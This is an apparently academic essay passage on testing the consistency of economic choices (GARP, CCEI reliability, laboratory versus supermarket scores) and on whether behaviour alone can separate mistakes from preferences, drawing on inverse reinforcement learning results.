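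If the researcher knows the quantities of the missing good but not its prices, the test can still detect some violations. If the shopper had bought a kilo of beans on both visits, the beans would have added the same amount to the cost of both bundles at either visit's prices, whatever the price of beans, so the violation would remain. If the quantities differ on every visit, some set of prices for beans can remove any violation. Heufer and van Bruggen (2016), in *Afriat in the Lab*, note that one missing good is enough for these results, and that Varian called his conclusion a "sad fact".

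Almost every dataset has this problem. Grocery receipts, for example, leave out rent, restaurant meals and holidays. James Cox argued in 1997 that if a test covers only part of someone's spending, a failure could mean either that their preferences are inconsistent or that weak separability fails, so that their ranking of foods depends on what else they buy. As an example of complete data, he pointed to the hospital patients who spent tokens.

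Heufer and van Bruggen reply that laboratory experiments avoid the problem. They prove that if the prices of the missing goods and the total spending on them are the same for every choice, the observed choices satisfy GARP exactly when the complete choices do. The missing spending adds the same amount to both sides of every comparison, so it cancels out. This condition rules out the explanation that removed the violation in the beans example, because the shopper spent nothing on beans on the first visit and 3 on the second.

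An experiment usually meets these conditions. Prices in the shops hardly change during a session, and participants normally have to spend the whole budget on what the experimenter offers. If they can take unspent money home, the researcher counts it as another good with a price of 1. The argument does require participants to treat each round separately, even though only one will count for payment. Heufer and van Bruggen cite evidence that people generally do. When shoppers are followed over a year, however, a heating bill or a birthday can change how much they spend elsewhere, so economists who test food purchases alone have to assume weak separability. Without it, a household could violate GARP in its food purchases while maximising a utility function over everything it buys.

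## Whether inconsistency is a stable trait of the person

A consistency score is calculated from one set of choices, and the same person might score quite differently next month or on another task. Researchers who link these scores to age, schooling or wealth are treating consistency as a stable trait.

If violations reflect a lack of skill, people who score low on consistency today should also score low in a month, and people who choose inconsistently between risky payoffs should also choose inconsistently between foods. If violations reflect passing noise, such as a distraction or a misread price, one score should predict the next poorly. But some people may be more easily distracted than others, or have tastes that change more often, so persistent scores would show a lasting difference between people that might not be skill. Scores that don't persist would be a bigger problem for the skill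 view, unless they are too noisy to measure skill.

### How noise hides a trait

Suppose lasting differences between people account for half of the variation in scores, and noise accounts for the other half. The reliability of the score is then 0.5. If everyone takes the test twice, the two sets of scores will have a correlation of only 0.5, although the trait hasn't changed at all. When two tests measure different traits, noise in both of them weakens the correlation:

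observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first score × reliability of the second).

If both reliabilities are 0.5 and the true correlation is 0.6, the observed correlation will be about 0.3.

*Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable* measured 25 biases in a nationally representative sample, then measured them again three years later. People's rankings on the biases were moderately stable. The correlations between the two rounds were much higher after a correction for noise, which used each person's other biases as extra evidence about the one in question.

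### Testing the same people twice

Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022), in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, tested how reliable consistency scores are. Participants made hypothetical choices about dividing money with their best friend, at exchange rates that varied from round to round. In the first two studies, everyone did the task in three formats (clicking on a graph, moving a slider and picking from a list of five options), then repeated all three. About five months later, 97 of the 148 people in the second study returned and did the graph version twice more.

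The table shows the reliability of two scores, the CCEI and the Houtman-Maks index. By the standard that Nitsch and colleagues adopted, a reliability below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and anything higher is good.

| Comparison | People | Choices per score | CCEI | Houtman-Maks index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study, same session | 53 | 20 | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Second study, same session | 148 | 40 | 0.43 to 0.52 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
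| Third study, same session | 97 | 40 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Second and third studies, five months apart | 97 | 80 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

None of these figures counts as good reliability. But the CCEI was about as reliable over five months as over a few minutes, as we would expect if part of the score reflects a lasting trait. The comparison slightly favours the longer gap, because those scores were based on twice as many choices and so should contain less noise.

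The format also mattered. In the second study, people always decided how to share money with a friend, but the agreement between a person's CCEI scores in different formats was only about 0.4.

Nitsch and colleagues also reanalysed five published experiments. For four of them, they split each person's choices into two halves and compared the scores. The reliability of the CCEI ranged from 0.18 to 0.50 across the five, with the Dutch experiment highest. The four split-half figures are probably too low for the full experiments, because half a test is less reliable than a whole one. A standard correction would raise the Dutch figure to about 0.67, but this is only a rough guide, because the correction assumes that a score averages over all the choices, whereas the CCEI depends on the worst violation.

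Low reliability can come from a lot of noise or from small differences between people. Nitsch and colleagues think small differences are the main cause, because most participants were highly consistent. They also let people in the third study revise some of their choices. If slips had caused the noise, this should have made the scores more reliable, but it didn't, and average consistency fell slightly. Other experiments have found that revisions make people more consistent, so the procedure in this study may have been a poor way to get people to correct slips.

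Their other argument is that a person's scores varied little between measurements. For tests with at least 20 choices, the CCEI typically varied by 15% of the score. But 15% of 0.9 is about 0.13, which is more than enough to move someone from above the 0.95 cut-off to below the 0.90 cut-off. Noise therefore seems to be a substantial part of the problem.

Low reliability tends to weaken a score's correlations with other measures. If the CCEI's reliability is 0.5, its correlation of 0.19 with the Cognitive Reflection Test in the Dutch experiment would be about 0.27 without the noise in the CCEI, and higher still without the noise in the other test. Noise would also have weakened the link with household wealth rather than created it. In small samples, though, a noisy score makes real links hard to find, and those that reach statistical significance tend to be overestimates.

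Comparisons between large groups are safer because the noise in individual scores largely averages out, so the Malawi schooling trial, for example, didn't need a precise score for each woman.

### Practice without feedback

A person's score also depends on how familiar they are with the task. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 menus of lotteries five times, without feedback. Each menu had two to four lotteries. Participants could put off a choice, but if the computer later picked that menu for payment, they had to choose then and pay a fee of £0.50 or €0.50.

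| | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fit some strict ranking of the lotteries | 34% | 57.5% |
| Choices fit expected utility | 24% | 40% |
| Average number of choices (out of 15) to change to fit a strict ranking | 1.45 | 0.86 |
| Average time per choice | 20.7 seconds | 8.1 seconds |

The menus and their order were identical in the first and last rounds, so the last round wasn't an easier test. Earlier studies of practice without feedback found mixed results, but each had only about 50 participants and used only pairs of lotteries.

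One explanation is that people were working out what they wanted. At the end, the researchers showed participants the pairs on which their first and last choices differed, without saying which choice came first. In 71% of cases, people said they preferred the lottery they had chosen last. But they may also have settled on a simple rule. Someone who always picked the lottery with the lowest chance of paying nothing would pass every round, provided they broke ties the same way each time. People would also get faster at applying such a rule with practice.

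*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis*, another version of the paper, says these participants "converged" to utility maximisation. "Converged" fits the evidence better than "learned", because the experiment doesn't show what changed in how people chose.

Consistency tended to persist between rounds. About 80% of the people who were consistent in the first round were also consistent in the second, and 90% of those who were consistent in the fourth were also consistent in the fifth. These figures include people whose choices fitted a single ranking throughout the experiment once Dohmen and Gerasimou treated changes in those choices as signs of indifference. The rankings were less stable. Of the 81 people with a strict ranking in both of the first two rounds, only 42 had the same ranking in both. In the last two rounds, 99 out of 141 did. So people can be consistent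 within each round while their tastes, or at least their choices, change between rounds.

People who became consistent during the experiment scored slightly higher on a test of cognitive ability than those who never did (63% of answers correct, against 58%). A short experiment may therefore partly measure how quickly people get used to the task, since someone who would be perfectly consistent by the fifth round can look like a poor decision-maker in the first.

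### At the laboratory screen and in the supermarket

The studies described so far had people repeat the same task or a close variant of it. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared an experiment with everyday shopping. The researchers worked with a supermarket chain in southern China and identified 6,144 customers who had bought both meat and vegetables in every month of 2019 and 2020. Of these, 1,055 took part in an experiment at a nearby store. The customers did a 22-round version of the Dutch task, dividing 100 tokens between two accounts by picking one of 11 options. The researchers calculated one CCEI from these choices and another from each customer's 24 monthly totals of meat and vegetables.

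The averages were almost the same, 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but people who scored high in one were no more likely to score high in the other. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put people in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, was −0.011. The Houtman-Maks, money pump and minimum cost indices gave correlations between −0.007 and 0.050, none of them statistically significant.

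People may choose consistently when buying food but not when choosing between risky payoffs, or the reverse. To check, Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three tasks on similar screens: the risk task, dividing money with a stranger, and spending 50 yuan on ham and tomatoes. They also compared supermarket scores for different foods and different years.

| Scores compared | Customers | Rank correlation of CCEI |
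|---|---|---|
| Risk task and supermarket | 1,055 | −0.011 |
| Risk task and sharing task | 302 | 0.412 |
| Risk task and food task | 302 | 0.305 |
| Sharing task and food task | 302 | 0.254 |
| Different pairs of foods in the supermarket | 822 | −0.046 to 0.173 |
| Different pairs of years in the supermarket | 938 | 0.112 to 0.186 |

Scores on the experiment's food and risk tasks had more in common than scores for different supermarket foods did, so the setting seems to matter more than what people are choosing. The best check would be to compare the same people's scores on the food task and in the supermarket, but too few of the 302 participants shopped there often enough.

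The correlations between laboratory tasks may partly reflect the screen display that the tasks share. About a quarter of participants picked options near the middle whenever the two prices were similar. Of those who did this in the risk task, 45% also did it in the sharing task, compared with 20% of the others. Someone who follows the same habit in each task will get similar consistency scores, whether or not the habit suits what they want. Chen and colleagues also found that people became more consistent in the second half of the risk task, and that scores on the second and third tasks agreed slightly better with each other than with scores on the first.

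The supermarket scores became more stable when the researchers assumed more about preferences. Assuming that customers wanted more of both meat and vegetables whenever they had more to spend raised the correlations between years to 0.45–0.50. Assuming that money was always worth the same to a customer gave correlations of 0.26–0.43. A stricter test can detect more departures and so may separate people better. But the extra stability could also come from tastes. A family that buys less meat in months when it spends more on food will fail the first requirement every year, even if it shops carefully.

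Chen and colleagues also used the permutation test, which compares each person's choices with shuffled versions of the same choices. At the 5% level, it classed 77% of the 1,055 customers as approximate utility maximisers in the risk task but only 23% in the supermarket. People who passed in the risk task were no more likely than the others to pass in the supermarket (22.5% against 23.1%).

They conclude that supermarket choices are more random, but the test may instead be less able to distinguish real customers from random choosers on supermarket budgets. Simulated random choosers had an average CCEI of 0.85 on those budgets and 0.64 on the experimental ones, which left real customers less room to score higher. In the laboratory food task, where random choosers averaged 0.77, 44% of people passed.

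### Separate skills, noisy scores or different constraints

Noise alone is unlikely to explain why the laboratory and supermarket scores are unrelated. The correlations between years suggest that the supermarket CCEI has a reliability of about 0.15. If the risk task has a reliability of 0.5, as in the experiments by Nitsch and colleagues, and both scores measure exactly the same trait, they should correlate at about √(0.15 × 0.5) = 0.27. The observed correlation among 1,055 people was −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.05.

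The evidence is stronger for the scores that require people to want more of both goods. These scores are much more stable in the supermarket, so the correlation should be nearly 0.5 if they measured the same trait in both places, but it was −0.016. The reliability used in these calculations comes from other people doing other tasks, but the conclusion would change only if that figure were a large overestimate.

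Chen and colleagues suggest that consistency may involve several skills. They compare the experiment to solving an unfamiliar problem and shopping to performing a routine, and liken this to psychologists' distinction between reasoning ability and accumulated knowledge. In support of this, customers who shopped more often had higher supermarket scores, with a CCEI about 0.024 higher for every ten more shopping days a month, but they did not have higher scores in the experiment. Experience may have taught these customers to shop well. But monthly totals from many trips also vary less than totals from a few, so their scores could be higher even if they were no more skilled. People with higher scores on a reasoning test were better at avoiding obviously worse gambles in the experiment, but their CCEI was not significantly higher in either setting.

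The customers also faced different constraints in the two settings. In the experiment, the researchers set the prices and each person chose alone. In the supermarket, the researchers had to infer the price of "meat" from what each customer bought, so a month in which a customer bought more expensive cuts looks like a month with higher prices. Using only pork and leafy vegetables, or giving all customers the same monthly prices, made little difference to the results. Tastes also shifted with the seasons, as customers bought relatively more vegetables in spring. These shifts were real but small. Combining a customer's spring and autumn purchases lowered the CCEI by 0.012, while combining two random halves of the same purchases lowered it by 0.009.

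A more serious difference is that most customers were shopping for other people. Only 1.7% of the 1,055 lived alone, and more than half lived in households of four or more. Their purchases depend on what their relatives want, who is at home that month and what the family buys elsewhere. So the family may violate GARP for the same reason as the couple who ate different foods. A supermarket score could be slightly stable from year to year, because families differ in how much their needs vary, and still be unrelated to how the cardholder divides tokens on a screen.

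Different constraints alone can therefore explain the missing correlation, although the data don't rule out separate skills. Either way, the scores from the two settings measure different things, which may be why higher-income households scored higher in the Dutch experiment but lower in the Danish shopping data. It is also unclear whether the link between laboratory scores and wealth reflects a general ability or one that matters mainly for unfamiliar problems with numbers, such as choosing a mortgage.

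A study of people who live alone could help distinguish the two explanations if it recorded everything they bought and scored them at least twice in each setting. If their laboratory and shopping scores were still unrelated after correcting for noise, separate skills would be a much more likely explanation.

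## Whether choices alone can tell error from irrationality

More data could help distinguish a lack of skill from awkward circumstances, but some explanations of a violation fit equally well however many purchases a researcher records. For example, each of these four explanations fully accounts for the choices of the shopper who bought (2, 4) at prices (1, 2) and then (4, 2) at prices (2, 1).

| Story | What the shopper wants | What happened |
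|---|---|---|
| Wasted money | The highest product of rice and lentils | The shopper settled for a product of 8 on each visit when 12.5 was affordable |
| Changed tastes | To spend 80% on lentils the first time and 80% on rice the second | The shopper bought the best bundle both times |
| Two shoppers | One partner wants to spend 80% on lentils, the other 80% on rice | Each partner did one of the trips and bought their own best bundle |
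| Wrong record | The same thing on both visits | The shopper bought (4, 3) on the first visit and a clerk entered (2, 4) |

The clerk's mistake would be easy to miss, because (4, 3) also costs 10 at the first visit's prices. That bundle would have cost 11 on the second visit, when the shopper spent only 10, so the corrected purchases satisfy GARP.

A friend who wanted to help would need to know which explanation is true, because a shopper who wasted money should compare prices more carefully, while one whose tastes changed needs no advice.

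### Wants and ways of choosing

Behaviour depends on what people want and on how they turn their wants into choices. A record of purchases shows only the combined result, so it doesn't determine either one, just as knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 doesn't determine either number. We can infer what a shopper wants if we assume that they choose perfectly, or how well they choose if we assume that we know what they want.

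In computer science, inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what someone wants from their behaviour. It overlaps with revealed preference theory. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) uses Afriat's theorem, for example, to check whether an opponent's radar is maximising a utility function.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove how little behaviour reveals when we don't know how someone chooses. In their setup, a reward function R does the job of a utility function and gives a number to each action in each situation. A policy π lists what the person does in every situation. A planner p is a way of choosing, biases included, that turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function fit the person's behaviour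 if

p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. To prove it, choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Suppose our shopper cares only about beans but buys (2, 4) at the first prices and (4, 2) at the second, regardless of what they want. The receipts fit this account perfectly.

More choice data would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will do. The problem affects anyone who has to choose on the person's behalf, but not forecasting, because all the pairs that fit make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever someone choosing for the person does, there is a reward function under which the loss is at least half of the largest loss possible.

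Behaviour may not determine a person's reward function, even when we know that the person plans well. For example, if we add a bonus for arriving in a situation and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, when the person leaves, the best plan stays the same. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), Magnac and Thesmar established this in 2002. To resolve the ambiguity, *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) fixes the reward for one "anchor" action in every situation, which is enough to determine the others. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that observing someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the rewards up to a constant. But neither solution works unless we know how the person turns rewards into actions.

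### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A shopper who wants beans and always buys rice and lentils seems absurd, and we might hope to exclude such accounts by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes them both. They then construct three strange accounts that fit any behaviour:

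- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit.
- The person maximises perfectly, and gets a reward of 1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else.
- The person always picks the worst option, and gets −1 for whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else.

Any account that fits contains enough information to generate the behaviour, because applying its planner to its reward function produces that behaviour. So no such account can be much simpler than a bare description of the behaviour. Each of the three strange accounts adds only a few lines of code to that description, so each is one of the simplest available.

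Reversing both what a person wants and how well they pursue it also leaves the behaviour unchanged. Someone who wants good food and mostly manages to get it behaves the same as someone who hates good food and mostly fails to avoid it. The reversal takes very little extra code, so favouring the simpler account barely helps to distinguish what a person wants from the opposite.

These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could express the sensible account in a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the account most of us would endorse is more complex than the strange ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each choice and what counts as a mistake, which people disagree about. They describe their arguments for this as mostly qualitative. The conjecture could be wrong if the shortest way to describe what people do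 is to say what they want and where they go wrong. The sensible account would then be about as simple as the strange ones, but it would still have almost no advantage over its reverse.

The theorem shows that we can't reject the absurd accounts from behaviour alone, though it doesn't make all the accounts equally believable. Armstrong and Mindermann call the extra premises we need normative assumptions. They point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Economists rely on such assumptions too. A GARP test assumes that people maximise perfectly, while statistical error models and richer models of choice make other assumptions about how people choose instead.

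### Letting people correct themselves

One way to find out whether a choice was a mistake is to ask the person who made it. Nielsen and Rehbeck did this in a laboratory with 110 participants, mostly undergraduates. For each of six axioms, participants first decided whether to have it determine a choice for them or to choose for themselves. Between 82% and 90% endorsed each axiom. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked to provoke violations. People who had endorsed an axiom broke it in 30% of cases, and those who hadn't broke it in 24%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

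Finally, participants saw each conflict on one screen, with the axiom beside their lottery choices. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both, or change nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed lotteries to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contraction condition | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
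| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the axioms | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

At this last stage, people had their original information and could also see how the rule applied to their choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that people who kept the rule and changed their lottery choices had originally chosen wrongly by their own standards, while those who dropped the rule had been mistaken to endorse it. By this measure, nearly half of the violations were mistaken choices, but the share was much lower for dominance and independence. Both axioms involve mixtures or probabilities, so participants may have rejected what the axiom implied or not understood it.

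Some of the unresolved conflicts may only reflect tiredness. In a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost $1, participants left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

Participants may also have changed their lotteries to please the researchers. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom, such as a rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should choose C over A. They presented these rules in the same way as the axioms, but only about 11% of participants endorsed them. When people resolved a conflict with one of these rules, they changed their lotteries in 36% of cases, compared with 79% for the real axioms. A general urge to obey rules therefore can't explain the whole result. But participants could probably guess which rules an economist would approve of, so they may still have been trying to win approval.

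The evidence is even weaker for independence. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their lotteries in 31% of conflicts with independence and in 31% of conflicts with its opposite. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute this to noisier answers online, but with equal rates, the revisions are no evidence that people see violations of independence as mistakes.

Some revisions may not correct an error. One participant said the choices that broke the rule were "the ones that troubled me most to choose". Someone who can hardly decide between two lotteries might use the rule to settle the matter, even though their first choice didn't contradict any preference they had.

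### Looking inside the chooser

Another approach is to look at the process that leads to a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want money and, judging by the cards, expect to win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and take his confident play as a sign that he will. In this hand the two aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. If we could read her reasoning step by step, we could see whether she judged her chances by the cards or by Bob's manner, but we would still have to know which process in her head represented "chance of winning".

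Kurtz-David, Persitz and colleagues (2019), in *The neural computation of inconsistent choice behavior*, used brain scans to look for the source of violations. In the scanner, 33 people divided a budget between two equally likely accounts up to 108 times, on the same kind of graph as in the Dutch experiment. All violated GARP, though their median CCEI was about 0.96.

To relate violations to brain activity, the researchers needed a score for each choice. For each person, they searched a family of utility functions with two adjustable numbers for the one that made the person's choices look least wasteful. They scored each choice by how much the person's overall waste fell when they left that choice out.

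Higher scores were associated with more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal, anterior cingulate and posterior cingulate cortex. Activity in these regions also rose with the fitted utility of the chosen bundle, and earlier studies had linked them to valuing options. The team's model explains why activity might be higher during worse choices. In the model, the value someone assigns to an option is its usual value plus a random fluctuation, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. If two options are usually worth 4 and 2, the person chooses the second only when the fluctuations overcome the gap, which typically requires an unusually large boost to the second option's value.

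Clumsy cursor movements or misreading the graph could also cause violations, so Kurtz-David and colleagues measured both. In one task, participants moved the cursor to a marked point on a line. In the other, they had to find a point from its coordinates. People who missed by more were not significantly less consistent in the main experiment (the correlations were 0.144 and 0.105). But the samples were small (Aguiar and Kashaev, who reused the data, had 23 people for one task and 25 for the other), so either result is compatible with a true correlation of 0.4. Finding coordinates also differs from judging a price from the slope of a line, so the second task doesn't rule out misread prices.

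The link with brain activity also depends on the fitted utility function. Two scores that didn't assume a formula for utility showed no link, perhaps because most choices then scored zero. But the link remained with a different formula and after controlling for how difficult each choice was.

Even if violations do arise as people value their options, we can describe them in two ways. If the value someone puts on rice rises for a few seconds, they may have miscalculated a stable preference or briefly had a different one. The model is a random utility model, the kind economists use to represent varying tastes. Kurtz-David and colleagues accept that the fluctuations could come from attention, rules of thumb or neural noise. They also question whether this inconsistency is a failing, because physical limits restrict how precise neural signals can be.

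Imprecise perception, like salience, may look like a dislike of risk. *Rapid changes in risk attitudes originate from Bayesian inference* describes earlier work by the same researchers linking risk aversion to how noisily people's brains represent magnitudes.

### What each kind of evidence can separate

| Evidence | What it could reveal about the shopper | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
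| The shop's own records | Whether the first purchase was (2, 4) or (4, 3) | Why the shopper bought it |
| Another visit at the same prices | Whether purchases vary when prices don't | Whether slips, moods or a liking for variety cause the variation |
| Time taken to choose | Whether the decision was probably a close one | Whether the shopper misjudged the bundles or had different tastes that day |
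| Stated reasons | Whether someone misread a label or shopped for a partner | Whether the explanation is true |

Validation records are the best evidence about errors in the data, and can reveal their cause. Aguiar and Kashaev report that one shopping panel overstated prices partly because the company that ran it filled in some prices itself and ignored discounts. But such records can't show what a shopper meant to buy. The cursor task avoids this problem because participants are told where to click, so any miss must be a slip.

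Repeated choices separate causes that come and go from those that persist. If the shopper buys (2, 4) every time the prices are (1, 2), a random slip is an unlikely explanation, but the shopper may still be judging quality by price. If the purchases vary, there are many possible reasons. *How Consistent Are Consumers in Their Decisions?* lists several from earlier research, including complicated tasks, mistakes, not caring about the answer and switching on purpose.

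Response times are harder to interpret. In the brain-scan experiment, people took longer over difficult choices and were slightly less consistent in them, as we would expect if small fluctuations can tip a close decision. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study, people who changed their lotteries to fit independence first clicked after about 28 seconds, compared with 41 for those who dropped the axiom and 27 for those who left the conflict unresolved. A quick click could therefore mean either that someone felt strongly about the axiom or that they wanted to move on.

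Asking people for their reasons can reveal the widest range of causes, but it depends on them knowing why they chose as they did and reporting it truthfully. Combining their answers with other evidence can make one explanation much more likely. Suppose the shop's records confirm both purchases, and the shopper, who lives alone, says they misread the labels and would have preferred the cheaper bundle. Someone could still insist that the shopper's tastes changed between visits and changed again when the researcher asked. Purchase records couldn't refute this, but we reject it because we assume that people's tastes rarely change just as someone asks about them.
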